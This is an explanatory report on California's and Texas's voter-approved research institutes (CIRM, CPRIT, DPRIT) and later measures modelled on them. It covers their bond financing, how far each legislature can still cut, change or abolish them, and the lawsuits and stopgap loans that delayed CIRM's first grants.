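# Voter-approved, bond-funded state research institutes: CIRM, CPRIT and the measures modelled on them

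## What these institutes are and how they came to be

The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) and the Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) are state agencies that award grants for medical research. Unlike most research funders, each was approved by its state's voters, CIRM in 2004 and CPRIT in 2007, in a measure that allowed the state to borrow $3 billion to pay for it. Voters have since renewed both institutes, and both states have tried the same or a similar method in other fields of medicine.

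Bond funding addresses a problem of timing. Turning biomedical research into a drug that patients can buy usually takes a decade or more, as the Texas Tribune noted in a 2012 article on CPRIT. Legislatures, however, fund programs through appropriations, which authorize spending a stated sum and mostly last one year in California and two in Texas. A scientist who hires a team under one budget cannot be sure of money in the next. States also have little tradition of funding such work. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *A.G. File No. 2025-026* (2025), put private industry's share of American medical research funding at about 65 percent and the federal government's at about 25 percent, with state governments playing a much smaller part. A large state program is therefore a new expense in a budget that already covers schools, prisons and health care.

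The founders of both institutes wanted to decide the funding once, for about ten years. An institute's insulation is the degree to which its money, rules and existence are beyond the legislature's ordinary power to change. The two states insulated their institutes to rather different degrees.

Not everyone thinks the yearly budget is a problem. Robert Kaplan of the Stanford University School of Medicine was the named opponent of a California research bond on the November 2026 ballot. The argument against the measure in the California Secretary of State's voter guide, *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*, was that such bonds commit taxpayers to decades of debt and leave the state less able to respond when health priorities change. On this view, the legislature's ability to change its mind is a safeguard. CIRM's early history provides evidence for both positions.

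### Bonds, ballots and peer review

A state borrows by selling bonds, which it repays with interest over many years. It repays general obligation bonds from general tax revenue and backs them with its full credit, so investors' repayment does not depend on the success of whatever the money bought. The yearly payments of principal and interest are called debt service. For the 2026 measure, which allows $8.4 billion of borrowing, the voter guide estimated debt service at $500 million to $600 million a year for about 20 years, or $10 billion to $12 billion in all.

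A measure can reach a statewide vote by initiative or by legislative referral. In an initiative, citizens write the measure and collect signatures to put it on the ballot. The California Secretary of State's official record of the 2004 election gives the signature thresholds as 5 percent of the last vote for governor for an ordinary law (then 373,816 signatures) and 8 percent for a constitutional amendment (then 598,105). In a referral, the legislature puts the measure on the ballot. A California bond bill needs two-thirds of each house and the governor's approval before it goes to voters. Texas has no initiative, so referral is the only route there. An amendment to the Texas constitution needs two-thirds of the legislature and then a simple majority of voters (Cave, 2025, *That's a wrap*). A simple majority of voters is also enough in California.

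Sponsors of an initiative draft the institute's charter themselves and present it to voters as a finished text, whereas a referral has to survive bargaining among legislators. California's two most recent research bonds show the difference. The philanthropist Gary Michelson wrote Proposition 38, a 2026 initiative, and gave its campaign $45 million. Half of the bond money will go to a single research institute, and opponents argued that only one in the state, which Michelson had co-founded, met the criteria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters approve Prop. 38 medical research bond measure* (2026). The other bond, Senate Bill 895, is a referral that Senator Scott Wiener first proposed at $23 billion. It shrank to $12 billion, missed the November 2026 ballot, and was cut to $7.5 billion in a compromise with legislative leaders and the governor's office, according to the Los Angeles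 Times' *$7.5-billion mini-NIH plan goes to California voters under bill signed by Newsom* (2026).

In peer review, outside scientists who work in the field score grant applications. Statutes usually require that awards be based on scientific merit, as determined by an open and competitive peer review. The digest of Senate Bill 895 on CalMatters' legislative tracker is an example. The requirement is meant to keep politicians and the institute's own board from picking favorites.

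### California: money for research that Washington would not fund

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can grow into any tissue. Deriving them destroys the embryo, and from the mid-1990s Congress barred federal money for research that created or harmed embryos. The Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013), an independent review that CIRM requested, traces what followed. In 1998 James Thomson and colleagues showed that scientists could keep lines of these cells alive in the laboratory. The Clinton administration wrote rules in 2000 for grants to study the cells, but left office before awarding any. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal funds would support work only on cell lines that already existed on that date. Supporters of the California measure said this limit held federal spending in the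 field to about $25 million a year, according to California Healthline's *California Residents Approve Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*.

California had passed a law permitting embryonic stem cell research in 2002, so researchers there had permission but lacked money. Scientists, university leaders and patient advocates put forward an initiative, Proposition 71, and Robert Klein, a real estate developer, chaired the campaign. The measure authorized $3 billion in bonds and created CIRM under its own governing board, the Independent Citizens' Oversight Committee (ICOC). It also added a right to conduct stem cell research to the state constitution. *California Says 'Yes' to Stem-Cell Research* (Knight, 2004) reported that the bonds would raise about $300 million a year for a decade. That is twelve times the federal sum that supporters had complained about. The measure passed on November 2,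 2004, the day Bush won re-election.

The original reason for the institute soon weakened. In 2006 and 2007, Kazutoshi Takahashi, Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues showed how to reprogram adult cells into cells closely resembling embryonic ones, which made the field somewhat less dependent on embryos. In March 2009, President Obama lifted the Bush restriction. Less than five years after the vote, California was still borrowing to fill a funding gap that Washington had partly closed. Critics of ballot-box funding object to this kind of rigidity.

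But federal funding was less secure than it looked. In August 2010 a federal court ordered the government to stop funding embryonic stem cell research. An appeals court suspended the order the next month and reversed it in April 2011. California's grants did not depend on the case. CIRM also took account of the new reprogramming methods when it updated its strategic plan, so its fixed sum did not confine it to the science of 2004. This suggests that an institute insulated from the budget can still change direction within its field, though moving the money to a different field would have been harder.

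### Texas: more money for a cause that already had some

The Texas campaign argued for more money and faster progress in cancer research, which the federal government already supported on a large scale and which faced no restrictions comparable to those on stem cell research. Cathy Bonner, an Austin businesswoman who had served in Governor Ann Richards's administration, took up the idea of a state cancer fund after Richards died of cancer in 2006. Lance Armstrong, the cyclist and cancer survivor, became the campaign's best-known advocate, and Governor Rick Perry, a Republican, backed it. The legislature referred a constitutional amendment, Proposition 15, to the voters, who approved it in November 2007.

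CPRIT began with $3 billion to spend at $300 million a year, the same rate California had planned. Its remit was broader than that of California's institute, covering prevention and the commercial development of treatments as well as research. The Texas Tribune reported that by late 2012 CPRIT had awarded $802 million over three years, with 66 percent going to research projects, 27 percent to prevention and data collection, and 7 percent to commercialization.

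Although CPRIT had a ten-year fund, the state's leaders pressed it for faster results. In October 2012 Perry and the heads of the two legislative chambers wrote to CPRIT, urging it to do more commercial work so that new treatments would reach patients within three to five years. Drug development usually takes a decade or more. Borrowing can protect a research program from the state budget cycle, but officials who appoint the board, as these three did, still have other ways to press for early results.

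### From the bond sale to the laboratory

The money reaches a scientist in four steps.

1. The state sells general obligation bonds to investors, normally in batches as the institute needs cash.
2. The proceeds go into an account for the institute. CIRM can draw on its account under a continuous appropriation, a standing authorization that needs no new vote of the legislature. CPRIT has to wait for the legislature to release its money in each two-year budget, which is why a Texas House committee could meet in late 2012 to discuss whether to go on funding it.
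3. The institute invites applications and outside scientists score them. The governing board then makes the final decision: the ICOC in California, and a body called the Oversight Committee in Texas.
4. The institute signs an agreement with the university, hospital or company that employs the successful applicant, and pays out the grant. CIRM can also make loans, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 71* (2004) notes.

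Debt service starts soon after the first of these steps and continues long after the last. Proposition 38 changes the third step for half of its money, which will go to one institute that the California Department of Public Health chooses using criteria in the measure. The other half will go to competitive grants.

### The measures so far

The table below lists the founding votes, the renewals and the later measures modelled on them. Some of the vote counts are firmer than others. California's Secretary of State published the official 2004 figure, and Ballotpedia's *California Stem Cell Research Institute Bond Initiative (2020)* gives the certified 2020 result. For the 2025 Texas vote, Texas Policy Research reproduces the Texas Secretary of State's unofficial returns; press reports from different stages of the count vary. The 54.2 percent for Proposition 38 comes from Daily Bruin's *Prop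 38 passes, authorizing $8.4B bond for immunology and immunotherapy research* (2026), which describes an unfinished count on the evening of November 9, 2026. The state had until December 11 to certify the result, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026). The Texas shares for 2007 and 2019 are approximate.

| Measure | Vote | Purpose | Sum | Source of money | Route to the ballot | Share voting yes |
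|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 71 | November 2004 | Creates CIRM | $3 billion | Bonds | Initiative | 59.1% (official) |
| Texas Proposition 15 | November 2007 | Creates CPRIT | $3 billion | Bonds | Legislative referral | About 61% |
| Texas Proposition 6 | November 2019 | Renews CPRIT | $3 billion more | Bonds | Legislative referral | About 64% |
| California Proposition 14 | November 2020 | Renews CIRM | $5.5 billion | Bonds | Initiative | 51.09% (certified) |
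| Texas Proposition 14 | November 2025 | Creates a dementia institute | $3 billion | Cash from general revenue | Legislative referral | 68.57% (unofficial) |
| California Proposition 38 | November 2026 | Immunology research | $8.4 billion | Bonds | Initiative | 54.2% (provisional) |
| California Senate Bill 895 | Due March 7, 2028 | General science and health research | $7.5 billion | Bonds | Legislative referral | No vote yet |

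Voters in the two states have thus approved $22.9 billion of borrowing for research by this method, plus $3 billion in cash for the Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT). The DPRIT measure transferred the full $3 billion from the state's general revenue, according to the ballot wording in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas Proposition 14 results* (2025). DPRIT therefore follows CPRIT in its purpose and public vote but involves no borrowing.

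California's measures have tended to follow federal retreats from research. Proposition 71 was a response to the federal limits of 2001. Supporters of Proposition 38 pointed to federal cuts that had disrupted clinical trials, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented Senate Bill 895, which would set up a small state counterpart to the National Institutes of Health, as the opposite of President Trump's research policy. The case for the Texas measures has rested more on the diseases themselves. That emphasis may have helped the Texas measures with voters, but two states and a handful of elections are too few to show it.

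### What CIRM and CPRIT have left to spend

CIRM came close to shutting down in 2020. It had awarded about $2.7 billion by that year's election, according to the League of Women Voters of California's *Prop 14*, and the original bonds had stopped funding new projects in 2019. California Stem Cell Report (2020), a blog that follows the agency, reported that CIRM would begin closing that winter if it received no new funds. Proposition 14 passed by 366,464 votes out of almost 17 million, raising the total voters had authorized for CIRM to $8.5 billion. Almost all grant money since then has come from the $5.5 billion it added. The measure limits bond sales to $540 million a year, so the state probably cannot sell the last of the bonds before 2031.

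Voters renewed CPRIT in 2019, and its authorized total is now $6 billion. At $300 million a year, that sum would last 20 years from the first awards in 2010, or until about 2030. Early awards were somewhat slower, at $802 million in three years, or about $267 million a year. At that rate the money would last until about 2032. These dates are calculated from the authorized sums, are not forecasts by either agency, and would move if the pace of awards changed. They imply that both institutes will need new money at roughly the same time, in the early 2030s.

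## Choosing the legal form: what a legislature can still change

Both institutes have authority to spend borrowed money into the early 2030s, but how far they can rely on it depends on what their legislatures can do in the meantime. A legislature can ordinarily cut a state agency's money, change its rules, redirect its mission, or abolish it. The founders of CIRM and CPRIT limited those powers by choosing quite different legal forms.

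### Statute, constitution or both

An ordinary statute gives the weakest protection, since a later majority of legislators can repeal it. A constitutional provision is much harder to change. In both California and Texas, the legislature can only propose an amendment, by a two-thirds vote of each house, and the voters then have to approve it. California also has an intermediate form, the initiative statute, which the legislature cannot amend or repeal without the voters' approval unless the initiative itself allows it. In Texas, an ordinary bill can change anything outside the constitution.

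Both states combined a short constitutional provision with a longer statute because details go out of date, and correcting them in the constitution takes a statewide vote. The tradeoff is less protection than putting everything in the constitution would give.

In California, Proposition 71 added Article XXXV to the constitution. Its seven sections establish CIRM, state its purposes, forbid spending on human reproductive cloning, protect CIRM's money, create a right to conduct stem cell research, allow CIRM to use state bonds, and exempt its staff from civil service rules. Proposition 71 put the provisions on the board, the grant reviewers, spending limits and bond terms in an initiative statute. The text in CIRM's *The California Stem Cell Research, Treatments, and Cures Initiative of 2020* (2020) shows that Proposition 14, the 2020 renewal, amended and added to that statute but left Article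 XXXV as voters had passed it in 2004.

The Texas Legislature drafted CPRIT's constitutional provision, Article III, section 67, in 2007. The House approved the final version by 116 votes to 26 and the Senate by 24 to 7. Section 67 requires the legislature to establish CPRIT, lists what its grants may pay for, and sets out the borrowing in some detail. It has only one short subsection on who should run the institute, which allows members of the institute's decision-making bodies to serve four-year terms. The legislature put the rest in an ordinary statute.

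### Cutting the money

CIRM's money has about as much protection as a state can give. Section 4 of Article XXXV appropriates the funds continuously, so they do not lapse at the end of a fiscal year, and bars the legislature and the governor from moving them to any other purpose. Because this section is in the constitution, even a unanimous legislature could not override it without the voters. The initiative statute also appropriates the debt service from general revenue in advance, and the legislature cannot amend the statute's bond provisions.

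CIRM still does not receive bond money automatically. Proposition 71 limited bond sales to $350 million in any calendar year, though CIRM could carry unused room forward. It also required a six-member finance committee to decide whether each sale was "necessary or desirable". The members are the state treasurer, the state controller, the governor's director of finance, CIRM's chairperson and two board members whom the chairperson picks. A decision needs a majority of the committee, so the three state officials could block a sale by voting together. This gives the executive branch, rather than the legislature, a check on CIRM.

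In Texas the legislature kept control of CPRIT's funding. Section 67 provides that it "may authorize" bonds of up to $3 billion, with no more than $300 million in a year, but it need not reach either limit. The 2019 amendment, which the legislature drafted and the voters approved, doubled the total to $6 billion and left the yearly cap at its 2007 level. CPRIT can therefore spend for more years but not spend more per year, and inflation reduces what each year's money will buy.

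Section 67 sends the proceeds of bond sales to accounts within the state treasury. Texas Legal Guide's *Article VIII, Section 6 of the Texas Constitution* reproduces the rule that every withdrawal from the treasury needs a specific appropriation, which can last no more than two years. Section 67 contains no continuous appropriation for grants, so CPRIT has to request its bond money in every budget. The Legislative Budget Board's *Summary of Budget Recommendations* (2025) records a request of $600 million for 2026 and 2027, the most the constitution allows.

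Section 67 directly appropriates money only for debt service. Each year, the first money to reach the treasury that the constitution has not already committed elsewhere goes to pay what is due on the bonds. The constitution therefore guarantees payment to bondholders, but researchers depend on the next budget for their grants. Supporters can accurately call CPRIT "constitutionally backed", but a researcher planning a five-year project has no constitutional guarantee of funding.

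Texas legislators used this power in 2013, after a scandal over grant review. Both chambers' first budgets froze CPRIT's funding, the Texas Tribune reported. Texas Public Radio's *CPRIT funding contingent on passage of oversight bill* (2013) reported that budget negotiators then made about $594 million for the institute conditional on an oversight bill. The final budget provided $600 million over two years on that condition, according to SSTI, which follows state science policy. The voters' $3 billion authorization stayed in place throughout, but it could not have funded new grants without an appropriation.

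CPRIT's funding is more secure than an ordinary program's. The borrowed money does not compete directly with schools or prisons for this year's tax revenue, which removes one common reason to cut it. The legislature also starts from a figure of $300 million a year, and the 2026–27 recommendations stayed at that level. But these protections are political, and they can fail when an institute is in trouble, as they did in 2013.

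### Changing the rules

Proposition 71's amendment clause, section 8, allowed the legislature to change the initiative statute on several conditions:

- The bill could come no earlier than the third full calendar year after adoption, which meant 2007.
- It needed the votes of 70 percent of the membership of both houses and the governor's signature.
- The final text had to be available to the public and the press for at least 14 days before each house passed it.
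- The change had to "enhance the ability of the institute" to further the purposes of its grant and loan programs.
- The bill could not touch the bond provisions.

Seventy percent means 56 of the 80 Assembly members and 28 of the 40 senators. Proposing a constitutional amendment takes only 54 and 27. Adjusting CIRM's staffing therefore took slightly more legislative votes than asking voters to remove CIRM from the constitution. An opponent could also use the requirement to "enhance" the institute to argue in court that a bill with enough votes was invalid because it weakened CIRM.

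The sponsors also guarded against the legislature getting around these conditions by passing a general law on stem cell research and applying it to CIRM's grantees. Proposition 71 has CIRM write its own scientific and medical standards, which, with one stated exception, prevail over other "current or future state laws" on the same kinds of research. CIRM's board also sets its staff's pay, within the range that University of California medical schools and comparable nonprofit institutions offer.

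California's legislature used the clause to pass Senate Bill 1064, which became law on September 30, 2010. The original measure had limited CIRM to 50 employees regardless of how many grants it managed, and the bill removed that limit. It also required a performance audit every three years, a plan for replacing CIRM's leaders, and one for when the bond money ran out. Board minutes had to record each member's vote and any recusals, according to the text in the Institute of Medicine's *Senate Bill No. 1064* (2013). Other provisions dealt with Californians' access to the resulting drugs and the state's share of revenue.

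The bill's wording closely follows section 8. In its findings, the legislature declared an intent to "further enhance the ability of the institute" to manage public money by addressing concerns about oversight. The drafters seem to have wanted this reason on record because audits and disclosure do not obviously enhance a grant program. The bill restated the board's size, unchanged at 29 members. It shows that the legislature could add checks and loosen limits, but it did not test how far legislators could go against the institute's wishes.

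An earlier attempt failed in 2008, when Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed Senate Bill 1565, which dealt with access to treatments and would also have removed the priority that Proposition 71 gave to certain kinds of stem cell research. Section 8 leaves the governor free to veto such a bill, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, as it does for any other bill.

Section 8's limits do not apply to voters. The 2020 initiative, Proposition 14, widened CIRM's scope and restructured its governance in one measure. California Stem Cell Report's *From Royalties to 'Vital' Research Opportunities* (2019) described these changes before the vote. The sponsors did not need a 70 percent vote, only enough signatures and a majority of voters. Because Proposition 14 is an initiative statute, the legislature can amend it only as the measure permits or with voters' approval.

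CPRIT has no comparable protection. In 2013 the legislature dissolved its entire governing board through an ordinary bill, as BioCentury's *Texas revises CPRIT, moratorium continues* reported. The same bill tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and grant review. The legislature also limits CPRIT's staff and top salaries through the state budget. In California, changing the number of employees took a 70 percent vote. The Legislative Budget Board's proposals for 2026–27 raised CPRIT's staff limit from 44 to 54 but left out a 10 percent increase in the pay ceilings for the chief executive and chief scientific officer, although the money would have come from CPRIT's own bonds.

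The Texas legislature cannot by itself relax the matching requirement in section 67. Before CPRIT makes a grant from bond proceeds, the recipient must have funds equal to half the grant dedicated to the same research. A laboratory that wants $1 million has to show $500,000 of its own. If the requirement turned out to exclude good applicants with little money, dropping it would take another statewide vote.

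### Redirecting the mission

The two institutes have similar protection from their legislatures only over their field of research, which each state's constitution names. CIRM's purposes are stem cell research, research facilities and "other vital research opportunities" aimed at serious disease, while CPRIT's are confined to cancer. Neither legislature can simply redirect its state's bond money to, say, infectious disease research.

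Proposition 71's provision for "vital research opportunities" gives CIRM some room to change direction. Two-thirds of a quorum of its grant review group could recommend a project outside the usual categories if the project offered a substantially better research opportunity, and the board would then decide. The reviewers and board have scientific reasons to use this power, and the legislature has no part in it.

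Texas legislators have more influence over small parts of CPRIT's budget and over its stated aims. For several budgets they required CPRIT to pass money to the state health department for the Texas Cancer Registry, about $6.2 million in the latest two-year period. The registry is a cancer program, so the transfer stayed close to the institute's field, but the legislature chose the project. Legislators can also add aims, and the original 2007 statute included creating high-quality jobs, which section 67 does not mention. In 2025 Senator Bryan Hughes introduced a bill to add "a reasonable return on investment for the state", according to a fiscal note from the Legislative Budget Board (2025). An aim like that could shift grants from basic biology toward companies with products close to market, without a constitutional amendment.

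An amendment to the House budget in the same session of the Texas Legislature went further. It would have sent any bond money that CPRIT had not spent by the end of August 2025 to the Texas Education Agency, to help reduce local school taxes. The amendment estimated the sum at zero, but it would have replaced the provision that lets CPRIT carry balances from one two-year budget to the next. CPRIT needs that provision because it pays out grants over two to seven years. The proposal also appears to conflict with section 67, under which the proceeds are for CPRIT to use for cancer work, and that constitutional text would give CPRIT a strong argument in court.

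Robert Kaplan saw this protection as a fault. Arguing against Proposition 38 in the California Secretary of State's voter guide, he said that ballot measures favor the most visible diseases over the best scientific opportunities, and he preferred a general research agency that could move its money as new opportunities appeared. His objection applies to any measure that names a field. It is weaker against one with an escape clause like CIRM's, though that clause still limits the institute to medicine.

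### Abolishing the institute

Abolishing CIRM would take a constitutional amendment, because Article XXXV establishes it by name. Neither the article nor the 2004 statute sets an expiry date. The practical threat has been running out of money, as CIRM nearly did in 2020.

Under the Texas Sunset Act, many state agencies, including CPRIT, have an expiry date. The Sunset Commission reviews each agency before that date, and the agency is abolished unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it. Opponents of CPRIT can therefore end it by blocking that bill. Its expiry date is September 1, 2029, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 102.003* (2026), and its next review falls in the 2028–2029 cycle.

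That date comes well before the money runs out. Budget staff expected CPRIT to make its last bond-funded awards in fiscal year 2032 and the state to issue the last bonds for it early in fiscal year 2035. If the legislature did nothing, the institute would close with three years of awards still to make. Section 67 requires the legislature to establish CPRIT, so the institute's defenders could argue that letting it lapse would violate the section. However, the section provides no remedy for a violation, and courts rarely compel a legislature to pass a bill.

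So far Texas has used this power in CPRIT's favor. The original expiry date was 2021. A 2017 law moved it to 2023 (Texas Comptroller, 2007), and legislators later extended it to 2029. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 39* (2019) also repealed a separate time limit on CPRIT's grant awards. Legislators understood that the second $3 billion would be of limited use if CPRIT lost its authority to award it, and their response is probably the best evidence that a sunset date need not be hostile. Each new date still gives legislators a chance to bargain, though, and the 2013 budget showed what they may ask for when CPRIT needs their vote.

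### When insulation protects a mistake

A measure's sponsors will get some things wrong, and California's arrangement keeps politicians from fixing those mistakes as well as from changing the good provisions. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state body that reviews California's government, made this complaint about CIRM in *Stem Cell Research* (2009). It wanted a smaller board and a clearer division of work between CIRM's chairperson and its president.

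The text of Proposition 71 supports the second point. It assigns the chairperson to "lead negotiations" for intellectual property agreements and the president to "manage and execute" them. It also puts the chairperson in charge of bond financing and the president in charge of budgets. Two capable people could make this arrangement work, but it invites disputes over who is in charge. If CIRM were an ordinary agency, the legislature could have corrected the problem in its next session.

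Defenders of the design reasonably answer that a legislature can use any rule it can easily change to apply pressure, including rules that look purely administrative. Legislators who disliked CPRIT's grants could leave its bonds and mission alone and reduce its staff limit until it could not review applications. On this view, protecting the whole institute from such pressure is worth making a few mistakes hard to correct, and legislators can still correct some of them when they broadly agree, as they did with SB 1064.

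The answer is persuasive about money but much less so about the employee cap. Capping the staff at 50 did nothing to protect research from politicians and, if anything, made CIRM less able to manage its grants. The cap lasted almost six years because the sponsors had applied one amendment rule to nearly the whole statute. They could have made the funds, the mission and the institute's existence hard to amend, while letting a simple majority raise the staff limit but not lower it. Texas made the opposite mistake by fixing constraints on its institute, the yearly cap and the matching-funds duty, in the constitution while leaving the release of the institute's money to the ordinary budget.

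### The institutes compared

DPRIT, one of the two newest measures, builds on CPRIT's model, as Evans (2025) describes, with up to $300 million a year for ten years. Its $3 billion is cash, so the legislature has no future bond sales to withhold. But DPRIT, like CPRIT, is on the Sunset Commission's list of agencies.

Proposition 38 is an initiative statute without a constitutional article. During the campaign, its supporters presented rigidity as a selling point, assuring voters that the requirements for sharing revenue with the state were "locked into this measure". A council of university and research institute representatives would award half the money as competitive grants, and the measure creates no research agency like CIRM. The governor's administration would have some influence, since the state health department would select the single institute to receive the other half.

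The table shows what each legislature can do without returning to the voters.

| Institute or measure | Cut the money | Change the rules | Redirect the mission | Abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | No. The constitution protects its funds, and the legislature cannot amend the 2004 bond provisions. | Only within limits. The 2004 rules require 70% of both houses, the governor's signature and a change that "enhances" the institute. | No. The constitution states its purposes, though CIRM has some room to widen its own work. | No. The constitution establishes it. |
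| CPRIT | Yes, by withholding the appropriation that it needs every two years. | Yes, by ordinary bill, except for the borrowing limits and matching-funds duty. | Not away from cancer, but legislators can add aims and steer money within the field. | In practice yes, by letting it expire on September 1, 2029. |
| DPRIT | Harder than for CPRIT, because the measure transfers the full sum in cash. The two-year limit on appropriations is still the general rule for treasury money. | Yes, by ordinary bill, for anything outside the constitutional amendment. | Not away from dementia and related disorders. | Possibly, through sunset review. |
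| Proposition 38 | Not by amending the measure, unless its text permits. | Only as far as the measure permits. | Only as far as the measure permits. | There is no new state research agency to abolish. Repealing the program would need the voters unless the measure permits otherwise. |

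## Getting from the vote to the first grant: lawsuits and stopgap money

Private citizens can sue even when a constitutional provision keeps the legislature away from an institute's money. Opponents of CIRM sued less than four months after the 2004 vote, and opponents of DPRIT sued nine days after the 2025 vote. By mid-November 2026 neither group had won a ruling against the institute it opposed, but CIRM had waited almost three years to sell its first bonds, and DPRIT had not opened a year after voters approved it.

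### How a pending suit stops the money

Someone who buys a 30-year bond might be unable to make the state repay it if a court later ruled that the state had no authority to borrow. Lawyers who advise on a bond sale therefore normally give investors a written opinion that the bonds are valid, and they are reluctant to sign one while a challenge is open. In practice, the state has to wait until the last appeal is decided, even if no judge has blocked the sale. The plaintiffs in the California case asked for an injunction and never got one, but the state sold no bonds until the case was over.

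In Texas a lawsuit can delay an institute earlier in the process. A constitutional amendment takes effect only after the governor certifies the election result, and a suit contesting the election can delay that certification. During that delay, the institute lacks legal authority as well as money.

A lawsuit that delays a program may serve the plaintiffs' aims even if they lose. The Life Legal Defense Foundation, an anti-abortion group, represented some of the California plaintiffs. After they lost at trial in 2006, Dana Cody, a lawyer with the group, said it had already achieved some of its aims because no state tax money had gone to embryo research for a year and a half, according to The Scientist's *California stem cell program is legal*.

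### The case against Proposition 71

In February 2005 taxpayer groups and opponents of stem cell research went directly to the California Supreme Court, asking it to immediately stop CIRM from distributing money, but in March the court declined to take the cases, as California Healthline's *State Supreme Court Declines To Hear Lawsuits* reported. Two taxpayer groups, People's Advocate and the National Tax Limitation Foundation, sued the ICOC and several state officials in Alameda County on April 6. The California Family Bioethics Council sued CIRM and its finance committee in Sacramento on July 8. The Alameda court combined the two cases, and Judge Bonnie Sabraw tried them in February and March 2006. In May she ruled for the state on every claim.

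The plaintiffs appealed and lost again on February 26, 2007, in the California Court of Appeal's unanimous opinion, *California Family Bioethics Council v. California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2007) 147 Cal.App.4th 1319. The court refused a rehearing on March 20. On May 16 the California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, with only Justice Joyce Kennard voting to hear the case, according to *State Supreme Court Rejects Challenge, Clearing Way for Stem Cell Bond Initiative* (Cutler, 2007). Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, noted that lawyers on both sides agreed the dispute could not go on to the federal courts because it concerned state law.

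The most serious claim rested on article XVI, section 3 of the California constitution, which forbids the state to give money to any institution "not under the exclusive management and control of the State". People's Advocate conceded that CIRM was legitimate, since the constitution establishes it, but attacked the ICOC, which exists only by statute and makes the final decisions on grants. The group argued that no official in the executive branch could change or rescind an award: "If the Independent Committee awards a grant, the grantee gets the money."

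That fairly described what Proposition 71's sponsors had intended, and the more they insulated grant decisions, the easier it became to argue that the state had lost control. The court answered that the state must control the purpose of the spending and be able to make sure the money goes to that purpose, but does not need the power to second-guess particular grants.

The judges found enough control of this kind in the text of the measure. Elected officials appoint or nominate 24 of the ICOC's 29 members, and University of California chancellors appoint the other five. The court contrasted this with a Fresno taxing authority that an earlier court had struck down, where private groups chose 11 of the 13 directors. Proposition 71 also requires at least 97 percent of the bond proceeds, after costs, to go to grants and grant oversight, and at least 90 percent of the grant money to go to research.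 CIRM must have an independent audit every year. The state controller reviews the audit and can refuse to pay for anything the measure does not authorize.

People's Advocate also argued that the outside scientists who scored the applications made the real decisions. The court treated these reviewers as advisers because the ICOC votes on every application, including those the reviewers reject, and trial evidence showed that it had often changed their recommendations.

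California initiatives may deal with only one subject. The Council argued that Proposition 71 covered several, because it allowed CIRM to fund "other vital research opportunities", changed conflict-of-interest rules and gave the ICOC broad regulatory powers. A measure meets the single-subject rule if its parts are "reasonably germane" to one another and to its general purpose. The court thought these provisions plainly were, since stem cell science overlaps with other fields and a research agency needs rules for its board.

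Initiatives sometimes fail the test. A court had earlier struck down an insurance measure whose sponsors had put two paragraphs about campaign contributions near the middle of a 120-page text. In 2004, by contrast, voters could read in the voter guide's official analysis that some money could go to other kinds of research.

The Council also said that the voter guide had misled voters by understating the cost. The guide estimated $3 billion in interest over 30 years. In October 2005 the state treasurer wrote that interest could cost $423 million more if CIRM's research grants had to be funded entirely with taxable bonds, which the state might need to use if it wanted royalties from discoveries. The court replied that the guide had given an estimate and stated its assumptions, and that the treasurer was comparing two kinds of bond, not correcting the guide. It added that complaints about a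 voter guide should be brought before the election, and that a plaintiff who sues afterward has to show that the guide profoundly misled the electorate.

Many ICOC members had a potential conflict of interest because they worked for institutions that would apply for grants. Proposition 71 barred them from decisions on their own employers' applications but let them vote on other institutions' applications. The Council pointed to CIRM's first awards, 16 training grants worth $38.9 million. About $33 million went to University of California campuses or other institutions with someone on the ICOC, and about $6 million went to institutions with no one on it.

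The court saw no proof of self-dealing in these figures, which could equally show that the board included people from the places that did the most stem cell research. The judges reasoned that voters had accepted some risk of bias in return for expertise when they approved the measure, and that courts should not strike a different balance. The ruling settled only whether the arrangement was legal.

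The plaintiffs' case was also hard to win because they challenged the measure as a whole rather than a particular use of it, and California courts uphold an initiative unless it is "clearly, positively, and unmistakably" unconstitutional. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, said after the trial that he had thought the cases very weak from the start, according to Consumer Watchdog. Even so, the lawsuits kept $3 billion of bonds off the market for more than two years.

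### Living on notes and a loan

Proposition 71 provided a $3 million loan to start CIRM. Its board approved the training grants on September 9, 2005, but had no money to pay them.

Proposition 71 authorized interim borrowing as well as bonds, and the finance committee used this power to approve up to $200 million in bond anticipation notes, which are short-term loans repaid from a later bond sale. Unusually, CIRM's notes would become a donation if the state lost the lawsuit, Consumer Watchdog reported. If the state won, buyers would get their money back with interest of up to 5 percent.

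Few ordinary investors would have accepted those terms. Three-year Treasury notes paid about 4 percent in October 2007. A one-year loan at 5 percent that might turn into a gift would be worth as much as a risk-free one at 4 percent only if the chance of losing the suit were below 1 percent. CIRM therefore looked for buyers willing to risk making a gift.

Six philanthropic organizations bought the first $14 million of notes in April 2006. CIRM used the money to pay 16 institutions $12.1 million for the first year of the training grants, which covered 169 trainees (CIRM, 2006). CIRM's *$181 Million Headed For Stem Cell Institute* (2006) lists the buyers of another $31 million of notes in November, led by the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation with $10 million. The Packard Foundation, the Sandler family's foundation and Intel co-founder Gordon Moore each bought $5 million.

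Most of the stopgap money came from the state. Governor Schwarzenegger promised a loan in July 2006, a day after President Bush vetoed a bill to expand federal funding for stem cell research, according to California Healthline's *State Loan to Stem Cell Agency Approved*. The finance committee approved $150 million in November, mostly from the general fund. With the start-up loan and the $45 million in notes, CIRM had raised $198 million without selling any bonds.

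The sum was enough to hire staff, hold reviews and begin a research program, but it was well below the average of $295 million a year that voters had authorized. CIRM also depended on a few rich donors and a sympathetic governor, since a governor who opposed the research could have declined to lend.

The state sold its first $250 million of stem cell bonds on October 4, 2007, less than five months after the Supreme Court ended the case. Individual investors bought $102.8 million of them, according to the California State Treasurer's *Treasurer Lockyer Announces Results of First Stem Cell Research Bond Sale* (2007). CIRM announced that more than $200 million of the proceeds went to research grants and $48 million went to repay the philanthropists' notes. The $150 million state loan was still outstanding.

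The delay did not reduce the total that CIRM could borrow. California Stem Cell Report (2007) noted that, with unused capacity carried over from earlier years, CIRM could borrow about $1 billion by the time of the first sale. But researchers lost time in the years when federal limits on their work were still in force.

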